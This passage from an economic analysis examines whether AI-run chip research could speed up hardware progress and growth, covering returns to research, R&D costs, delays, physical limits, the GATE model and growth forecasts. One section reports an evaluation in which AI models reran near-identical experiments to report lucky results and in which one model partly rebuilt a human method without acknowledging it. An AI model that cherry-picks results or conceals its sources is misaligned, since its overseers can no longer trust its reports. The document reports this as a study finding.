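independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and a million copies are worth ten. The formula applies to judgments on one question. Copies that work on separate questions can each add something, so the loss depends on how a company organizes them.

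*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on silicon research in the age of AI agents, warns that separate research groups may also waste effort by rediscovering the same innovations in parallel, which dilutes the return on the whole investment. It adds that competing solutions are unlikely to be identical, at least in the near term, so groups could gain by combining them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise lists duplicated effort as a source of diminishing returns to additional AI researchers.

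Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training instances differently and letting them learn from different experience. Using models from several companies might add variety sooner. The correlation therefore comes from how developers currently build AI, so a λ measured on today's agents could be out of date within a few years.

### Effort that multiplies within months

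Even if AI researchers behaved exactly like people, the historical estimate might not apply to much faster growth. Chip research effort grew 18-fold in 43 years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the potential size of the AI workforce was doubling every ten months. If the actual workforce grew at that pace, it would grow 18-fold in three and a half years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* forecasts a far larger increase for AI research, from the thousands of researchers at leading companies today to the equivalent of millions.

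Steady growth in research effort also makes delays hard to detect. Suppose progress depends on the research that companies did five years earlier. When effort grows 6.8 percent a year, the effort of five years ago is always 29 percent smaller than today's. This constant proportion is absorbed into the constant of the research equation, so the estimate of r is the same with or without the delay. But if effort doubles every ten months, the effort of five years ago is one sixty-fourth of today's, and a forecast that ignores the delay would count 64 times as much research as had had time to take effect.

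*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that companies can add computing power to a research field much faster and more cheaply than they can train people. It grants that research gets harder, citing Moore's law, but calls it "a strong assumption" that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have a negligible effect. That is reasonable, and even if λ were much smaller when effort grows quickly, the effect would still be large. A hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress tenfold with a λ of 0.5 and 2.5-fold with a λ of 0.2. But the historical record gives no reason to prefer either value.

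### What the research budget buys

The most measurable difference between human and AI research is in which inputs increase. Bloom and colleagues' historical estimate counts a dollar spent on test wafers the same as a dollar of salary, so their r of 5 is the return to increasing all research spending together. An AI that replaces only the thinking increases just that input, without adding the people, machines and wafers it needs for experiments.

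According to *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, based on a survey by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent $45.5 billion of their own money on R&D in the United States in 2021. Labor accounted for 65 percent of this, with $24.0 billion going to salaries and benefits, $5.0 billion to stock-based pay and $0.8 billion to temporary staff. Materials and supplies cost $4.0 billion, depreciation of equipment and buildings $2.4 billion, and items classed as "other" $8.3 billion.

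Companies that make chip manufacturing machines spent 58 percent of their R&D money on labor ($3.1 billion of $5.3 billion), compared with 69 percent across all US industries, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Chip research is therefore only a little less labor-intensive than research in general.

These shares are probably upper limits on what AI software could replace. Labor costs include the pay of technicians who run machines and prepare samples. The survey also leaves out research that companies such as TSMC and Samsung do in Asia, where much of the world's process development takes place. NCSES reports purchases of long-lived research equipment separately as capital spending, and the cost tables count them only gradually, as depreciation.

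With a labor share of 65 percent, the simplest calculation multiplies thinking and everything else in Cobb-Douglas form:

research effort = thinking^0.65 × equipment and materials^0.35

A 1 percent rise in thinking then raises research effort by 0.65 percent, so r with respect to thinking alone is 0.65 × 5, or 3.25. For chip research alone, the automation threshold rises from 20 to 31 percent. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold rises from 13 to 17 percent. This correction is smaller than Ho and Whitfill's for software, which divides r by three.

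The correction is larger if thinking and equipment are hard to substitute for each other. The table shows how much research effort rises when only thinking increases, for three values of θ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

| Increase in thinking | θ = 1 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Thousandfold | 89-fold | 14-fold | 2.9-fold |
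| Unlimited | no limit | 23-fold | 2.9-fold |

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 for the United States between 1968 and 2019. It measures research results by patent applications, which grew 3.2 percent a year, almost as fast as its measure of research capital (3.4 percent) and faster than the number of researchers (2.1 percent). The paper concludes that a shortage of capital limits research more than a shortage of people or ideas. If equipment is scarce, additional researchers, whether human or AI, would have less to work with.

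However, their measure of capital is weak for this purpose. It accumulates official figures for investment in research and development, which in national accounts includes researchers' pay. It therefore tracks past research spending in general, and only partly the machines and laboratories that researchers use.

*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole US economy. It attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to non-labor inputs, whose use grew much faster than the research workforce. It also finds that labor and capital are complements (θ is below 1). If chip research followed this pattern, much of the progress behind the r of 5 came from equipping researchers better, and adding AI researchers alone would reproduce only the smaller part that came from having more researchers.

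Companies can respond by buying more equipment. Suppose AI did all the thinking at almost no cost, and a company moved the 65 percent of its budget it had spent on staff into equipment and materials. It could then buy 2.9 times as much of both. Research effort would be about 67 times the old level at a θ of 0.75 and 8 times at a θ of 0.5. After this one-time gain, more AI labor would add almost nothing, so further gains would require the equipment budget to keep growing.

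The balance also differs between design and process technology. The equipment for chip design is mostly computers that simulate circuits and prepare layouts. Better chips make that computing cheaper, so a feedback loop through chip design supplies part of its own equipment. Process research needs wafers, furnaces and lithography machines, which don't become cheaper just because chips calculate faster. The human estimate of r therefore probably carries over better to design in this respect, although it comes from transistor counts, which owe more to process technology.

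### What AI has achieved when it does the research

Direct tests could settle some of these questions, but the existing ones come from software. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a human-written paper that neither model had seen, on a technique in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes.

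After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's failed to improve performance. Sol's score would have been 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training and drew on earlier techniques that the model had access to. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments and reported the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training).

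Coming up with ideas was only part of the problem. Two newer models had probably encountered the paper in training and knew the technique, yet neither fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score much better than those of a year earlier.

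Other agents have tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Together, these tests suggest that current agents are much closer to human researchers at carrying out work than at choosing what to do. They also show that people would have to check everything. Checking is more expensive in chip research, where a mistaken result may go into a test chip before anyone notices.

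None of these tests measures r. A score of 15 percent is a comparison of one run with one human result at a single budget. Experimenters would have to vary the number of agents and the difficulty of the problem to estimate returns.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a theory of what they would find. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree, some of which are too high for an agent to reach. Write h for the share within its reach, and measure human and agent effort by how thoroughly each has searched. Then

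improvements left = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Agents help find the easier improvements but not the harder ones. If h is 0.3, they can find at most 30 percent of the improvements people have left, so a million copies achieve no more than a thousand. Once the agents have finished, people continue at their old rate. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a given optimization problem, and stress that running the agent twice doesn't double that value.

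Their best evidence is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 successive improvements. Muon, a new training algorithm that people invented, cut the time by 21 percent in one step, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two of the contributions made with AI's help saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent by tidying up the code. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work for two days on improving a small model's training. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 percent faster. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

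The apple-picking model also fits ArchAgent's results in chip design. The system gained far less on the benchmark where human designers had competed for years, as one would expect if they had already found many of the easy improvements.

If the apple-picking model is right, the usual growth calculation is seriously flawed for partial automation. Davidson and colleagues assume that additional AI labor keeps adding to progress indefinitely on the tasks AI can do. In the apple-picking model, it stops adding once the agents have made all the discoveries they can reach, until a better AI raises h. Explosive growth then requires each generation of AI to improve the next by more than it was itself improved, which depends on how many discoveries lie just above the current AI's reach.

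*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a commentary on Cunningham and Shetty's work, argues that experiments on today's agents will understate the returns after full automation, because the plateau exists only while some discoveries remain out of reach. This objection holds for forecasts in which AI does all software research. It matters less for chips, where the striking forecasts assume AI does 5 to 20 percent of the work, because agents at that stage would still hit plateaus.

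All of these findings will date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest evaluations, reports that capabilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The plateaus may be moving upward too quickly for a test designed in one season to describe the next season's models.

### Measuring the returns to AI-run chip design

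Trammell proposes giving one well-defined problem, such as the training contest, to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment has to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel (λ) from the growing difficulty of the problem (β). Chip design suits such an experiment because simulators can score thousands of designs and earlier AI searches have run for months at a time.

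The experimenters would choose a component, such as a processor's memory system, and fix limits on its area, power and clock speed. They would score designs by how much computing the whole chip delivers per dollar on programs the agents had never seen. To estimate λ, they would start teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents from the same design and give each team the same number of weeks. To estimate β, they would give identical teams starting designs of increasing quality. If ten times as many agents make five times as much progress, λ is 0.7. If a team's rate of improvement is 15 percent lower when its starting design is twice as good, β is 0.23. Dividing λ by β then gives an r of 3.

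The experiment would need three features to give a meaningful answer. The better starting points would have to come from companies' unpublished work, because agents may remember published designs, as the newer models remembered the training paper. The simulation budget should grow with the team in some runs and stay fixed in others, to show how easily thinking replaces experiments. Human engineers should also work on the same problems with the same money. Without them, an r of 3 could mean either that AI has lower returns than people or that this component has lower returns than chips in general.

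The growth models depend on returns over many generations of AI models, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test with each new generation. A single generation might plateau within weeks, which would make r look close to zero. Even a good result would cover only design. To test AI-run process research, a company would have to give agents regular use of a pilot production line, where each round of experiments takes weeks and ties up machines that the company's own engineers need.

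## How far and how fast would growth forecasts move?

A new chip design takes roughly one to two and a half years to reach users, and it adds nothing to output until a factory has made the chips and a data center has installed them. The condition for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues derive leaves out this delay, the supply of factories and the physical limits of silicon. A plausible speedup in chip research would probably add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, or more if AI also did a large share of the economy's other work. Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by tens of percentage points, so most of the difference must come from other assumptions.

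### From design files to a working data center

The finished design files go first to a mask maker, then to a factory. The wafer times in the table follow Varas and colleagues' figures for advanced processes, and the other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Shorter case | Longer case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | 1 month | 2 months |
| First wafers | 3 months | 5 months |
| Packaging and testing the first chips | 2 months | 4 months |
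| Corrected masks and new wafers | none | 7 months |
| First large production batches | 3 months | 5 months |
| Packaging the chips and building servers | 2 months | 3 months |
| Installation in a data center | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | 12 months | 29 months |

In the longer case, the first chips contain a mistake, so the company pays for new masks and waits for another set of wafers. This is usual for custom chips, since few work the first time. Companies can overlap some steps, but production also takes time to ramp up, because early batches of a new chip often contain more faulty chips than later ones.

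The new chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considers this difference central to how investment behaves.

How long the replacement takes depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *GATE* assumes that 30 percent of installed capacity drops out each year, based on how often processors failed in a supercomputer. If both rates continue, about 70 percent of installed computing at any moment is less than a year old. If additions grew only 35 percent a year, the share would be 48 percent. Better designs therefore spread faster during the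 current investment boom than they would in a slump.

### What a delay does to explosive growth

A delay changes the mathematics of the feedback loop. Suppose AI does all chip research, with λ at 1, β at 0.2 and a starting pace of 35 percent a year, and that the number of chips stays fixed. The AI researchers now run on chips that engineers designed D years ago, so

growth rate of H at time t = 0.35 × (H at time t − D) / (H at time −D) × (H at time t)^(−0.2)

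where H is the quality of the newest design relative to the day AI takes over. The table compares a loop without a delay to one with a two-year delay.

| Years after AI takes over | Moore's law continues | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | infinite after 3.6 years | 12 |
| 6 | 8.2 | | about 360 |

With any fixed delay, chip quality stays finite at every date, because research at any time depends on chips whose quality is already settled. Progress still speeds up enormously, but a few years later than it would without the delay. Installed chips also trail these figures by two years. A constant delay doesn't move the threshold for acceleration, because it doesn't affect whether each round of improvement returns more than it started with.

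The delay matters less when AI does only part of the research, because the loop can then take decades to explode even without one.

### Better chips and more chips

When factories are full, companies can make a new chip only in place of an old one, so a design that does 20 percent more computing per wafer raises new computing capacity by only 20 percent. Making more wafers requires more factories. *GATE* cites a study of 635 construction projects between 1990 and 2020, in which factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

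Epoch AI's figures for 2026 allow a rough split of growth in computing power between more chips and better chips. Its *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPU AI processors in the third quarter than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about 21 percent more powerful on average. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 72 percent of the increase and better chips for 28 percent.

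The largest data centers give a similar split. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The ratio of seven to ten implies that about 70 percent of the growth in computing came from using more power and 30 percent from more computing per watt. Both comparisons are crude, because the earlier one covers a single quarter at one supplier and this one uses two records that different sites may hold.

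Industry-wide growth in new computing capacity of 2.5-fold a year is a continuous rate of 92 percent. If chips improve by 35 percent a year, that improvement accounts for 35 of the 92 points, and growth in the number of chips accounts for the other 57. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement to 70 percent, new capacity would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But if the investment boom ended at the same time and companies bought the same number of chips each year, new capacity would grow only 2-fold. Over the next few years, spending on factories and data centers could therefore affect the supply of computing more than faster research does.

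### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the programs that train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, it improves the chips. In the chip production loop, AI and the machines it controls make more chips, and eventually more factories. Forethought argues that each loop could accelerate without the other two.

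The software loop is the fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that companies can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Software has delays too, since a large training run can take three months or more, but developers can keep improving an existing model between runs.

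For chip technology, the delay for a design improvement is one to two and a half years, as in the table above. An improvement in process technology can take longer because factories may first have to install new machines. If AI does all the research, the loop accelerates only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. The lowest value from the industry's record is 1.7, so the chip technology loop would probably accelerate after full automation, unless experiments or a limit on parallel work held it back.

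The chip production loop doesn't need new ideas, so diminishing returns to research don't apply. But it needs robots or people to build and run the factories, and it ends up competing for land, energy and materials. It is also slow today, because a new factory takes about two years to build and then months to deliver its first wafers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed *GATE*, thinks that very capable AI might speed up factory construction or even bypass the existing chip supply chain, so the delays would shrink as AI improved. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts that assume today's construction times will still apply with far better AI. Today's times are a better guide for forecasts in which AI does 5 to 20 percent of chip research.

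### How far chips can improve

*GATE* assumes that computing efficiency starts at 10^18 operations a year per dollar of hardware, based on Nvidia's H100 processor, and cannot exceed 10^23. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement, or almost 17 doublings, which would take about 33 years at the pace of Moore's law. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

The model slows progress long before chips reach the ceiling. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Once chips are about 300 times better, they are halfway to the ceiling on that scale and improve half as fast as they otherwise would.

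The ceiling comes from a 2023 estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of how much computing the standard type of transistor, CMOS, could ever do with a given amount of energy. Their central figure is 5 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, which means each number is stored in only four binary digits. *GATE* converts this to about 3 × 10^14 at 16 bits but uses the 4-bit figure to set its ceiling, even though the model starts from the H100's speed at 16 bits. Using 16 bits for both lowers the ceiling to about 10^22 and the room for improvement to about 10,000-fold.

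Energy limits leave even less room for improvement. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. The 16-bit limit is only about 200 times higher. Ho and colleagues put one standard deviation of their estimate at a factor of five, which gives a range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The two data center records above imply that computing per watt has been growing about 43 percent a year. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 15 years. *GATE* gets from 200-fold to its much higher ceiling by assuming that electricity becomes ten times cheaper and that owners spread the cost of a chip over ten years.

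These limits apply only to CMOS. A 16-bit operation at the CMOS limit would still use about a million times the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a single bit. The real gap is smaller because an operation has to erase many bits, but a different kind of computer could still be more efficient. Nobody knows how long it would take to develop one. The returns of 5 come from decades of progress on silicon, so they are weak evidence of how much research it would take to switch to something else.

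A limit on chip quality also limits how much a chip explosion could add to output. The table shows the eventual rise in output under the three limits in Davidson and colleagues' model, with software and the number of chips held fixed.

| Chips improve | AI does 5 percent of production | 13 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | output × 1.3 | × 2.0 | × 4.9 |
| 10,000-fold | × 1.6 | × 3.3 | × 16 |
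| 100,000-fold | × 1.8 | × 4.5 | × 32 |

If AI does 5 percent of production tasks and chips improve 200-fold over 20 years, the improvement adds about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Moore's law alone, at 35 percent a year, would produce a 1,000-fold gain over 20 years if the limits allowed it, so faster research would mainly bring the gains forward. With bottlenecks between tasks, every figure in the table would be smaller.

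### What the GATE model predicts

*GATE* is the most detailed public model that combines chip research, chip supply and the wider economy. In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary machines, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software, choosing the mix that is best for people over their lifetimes. More computing lets companies train more capable AI, which can do more kinds of work and so raises output. Part of the extra output pays for more computing.

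The model starts with hardware research spending at $100 billion a year. Its developers took Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with the second-largest spending half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. This gives about $90 billion, close to the $92 billion that Varas and colleagues found for 2019.

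*GATE*'s research equation has the same form as the one economists use for Moore's law, but its input is money. *GATE* sets the parallelization penalty λ at 0.14, within a range from 0.0625 to 1. It multiplies the 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish by 0.35, because research spending also pushes up the price of research. At 0.14, multiplying the research budget by ten raises the pace of chip progress by only 38 percent. Doubling the pace would take about 140 times as much money, or $14 trillion a year, compared with $200 billion if λ were 1.

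The model's documents give different returns to hardware research. Epoch AI's online documentation lists 5.2, from earlier work by Davidson, who divided the growth in graphics processors' computing per dollar between 2006 and 2022 by the growth in cumulative research spending. His estimate supports the value of about 5 and uses a better measure of output than transistor counts, though it also relies on Bloom and colleagues' spending data. The technical paper sets β at 0.0769, which implies a return of only 1.8 (0.14 divided by 0.0769). If Davidson's 5.2 already measures the return to dollars, the paper's adjustment for rising research costs makes its return too low.

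More important for forecasts of AI-driven chip design, AI does not take over research tasks in *GATE*. AI does a growing share of the work that produces goods and services, and people can spend part of the proceeds on chip research, but AI never increases the progress made per dollar of research. The model therefore lacks the direct loop from AI doing research to better chips that contributes most to Davidson and colleagues' result.

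According to Epoch AI's announcement, its *GATE* model (2025) predicts growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year while automation is under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, write that growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks, but that growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. By default the model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

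*GATE* produces these results despite bottlenecks, since it assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which investors doubt that full automation is possible, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers displaced by AI cannot move to other tasks. Growth in that version was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

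Much of the speed comes from investment. The planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, when actual spending on computing was on the order of hundreds of billions. *GATE* does make rapid expansion expensive. If a year's new computing is a share x of the existing stock, its cost rises above the normal price by a factor of

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

In the model, expanding the chip stock by 10 percent costs 1.3 times the normal price per unit, expanding it by 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs 10 times. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that the industry now adds more than the existing stock each year, after allowing for old chips that drop out. Under the formula, that would cost about 14 times the normal price. Computing has not become nearly that expensive, so the model probably overstates how hard it is to expand chip supply at today's pace. Even so, its planner is far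 more willing to invest than real companies are.

### How much the hardware settings matter in GATE

According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most in the model include the returns to hardware and software research and the amount of computing that full automation requires. Epoch AI found that even with modest returns to both kinds of research, the world could gather enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades. These results come from changing several settings together, so they do not isolate the effect of chip research.

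With its default settings, *GATE* assumes that AI can do every task once developers have trained a system with 10^36.5 operations, counting software improvements as extra computing. That is about 60 billion times the 5 × 10^25 operations used in the largest training run at the start of 2025. Roughly, letting the AI work longer on hard problems covers a factor of 300, and better software covers at most 10,000. Better chips and more computing for training have to supply the remaining factor of about 20,000.

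At the model's starting pace of 27.5 percent a year, chips improve 16-fold in ten years, which leaves about 1,300-fold to come from spending more or moving existing computing into training. If chips improved twice as fast, they would improve about 245-fold, leaving about 80-fold. Faster chip research would therefore make early full automation much cheaper. But with λ at 0.14, the planner can't buy that speed at any sensible price, so the default version of the model gives little weight to the possibility that AI transforms chip research. One could measure the effect by running *GATE* with λ at 0.0625, 0.14 and 1 and everything else unchanged, including the return to research.

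### What a plausible speedup would add

The historical estimates can also give a forecast for the next ten years without an explosion. Suppose AI does 20 percent of all chip research, the high case for today's technology, and companies keep their engineers, who then get 25 percent more done. Research effort jumps by a quarter and afterwards keeps growing 7 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, chip quality relative to its old trend after t years is

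[(1 + 1.25 × (e^(0.07t) − 1)) / e^(0.07t)]^5

If designs take two years to reach data centers, the chips installed after ten years reflect eight years of faster research. They are 66 percent better than they would have been without it, which equals about a year and a half of progress under Moore's law. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, which give the same r, they are only 33 percent better.

The effect on output depends on what people use the chips for. The next table takes the 66 percent improvement and applies the weights that growth accounting and the growth models give to computing.

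| Use of the chips | Output after ten years | Addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues' value for a year of chip progress | 0.15 to 0.3 percent higher | 0.01 to 0.03 points |
| Ordinary computing, at its historical share of income | 2.6 percent higher | 0.25 points |
| AI does 10 percent of production tasks | 5 percent higher | 0.5 points |
| AI does 30 percent of production tasks | 16 percent higher | 1.5 points |

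The last two rows assume that AI labor easily replaces people, and their figures would be lower with bottlenecks. They also leave out the second round, in which better chips run more AI researchers. At exactly 20 percent automation and an r of 5, the second round would sustain the faster pace and add to the gains, but little of this effect would arrive within ten years. The calculation also assumes that all of the extra effort goes into better chips and none into cheaper design.

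### Forecasts with and without chip research

Mainstream forecasts leave out this feedback. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares estimates by banks, economists and AI researchers of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percent. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Because the estimates cover different quantities, including US output, world output and productivity, that figure only indicates the scale of the disagreement.

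Near the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 percent in total over ten years, as Potlogea and Ho report. Goldman Sachs economists have a higher estimate, a productivity gain of about 15 percent over roughly a decade, or 1.4 percent a year. They assume that AI can do moderately difficult office tasks, and they exclude outdoor and physical work. Both forecasts are based on how much of today's work AI can do, and neither includes AI speeding up research on the chips it runs on.

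| Forecast | Horizon | Growth | Treatment of chip research | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | Less than 0.2 points a year added in the US | None | AI affects few tasks and saves modest costs |
| Goldman Sachs | About ten years | About 1.4 points a year added to productivity | None | AI does moderately difficult office tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business rate | To 2075 | Rises from 2 to 2.5 percent | No separate chip sector | Scarce tasks limit output |
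| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry rate | To 2040 | Approaches 10 percent | No separate chip sector | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
| *GATE*, default | 2027 | 23 percent | Depends on money; AI does none of it | A planner invests heavily, and AI can eventually do every task |
| *GATE*, with extra frictions | When AI can do 40 percent of tasks | 12 percent | Same as default | Investors are unsure, and workers can't change tasks |
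| Davidson and colleagues, six-year simulation | Six years | Becomes infinite | AI does 5 percent of it, with r at 5 | AI does all software research, with no bottlenecks |

The difference between the forecasts near the top of the table and *GATE*'s 23 percent comes mainly from how many tasks AI can do and how much people invest in computing. It cannot come from AI doing chip research, because *GATE* does not include that possibility. Faster chip progress helps the model reach its high growth rates, but no published comparison isolates its contribution. The two versions of Jones and Tonetti's forecast, which differ only in how fast machines improve, show how much other assumptions can matter.

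Chip research accounts for much more of the result in Davidson and colleagues' model. If AI did 15 percent of the tasks in every sector except chip research, growth would not explode. In the six-year simulation, growth would still explode without AI in chip research because AI does all software research, but it would happen later.

The choice of r has a similar effect, because the model no longer predicts an explosion from 15 percent automation when r is 3.5 instead of 5. At either value, though, the 25 percent increase in research effort considered above would add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth over ten years, unless AI also did a large share of ordinary work. A forecast for the next decade therefore depends more on investment and on automation outside the chip industry than on how quickly chip research gets harder. Over several decades r matters more, until chips approach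 their physical limits.
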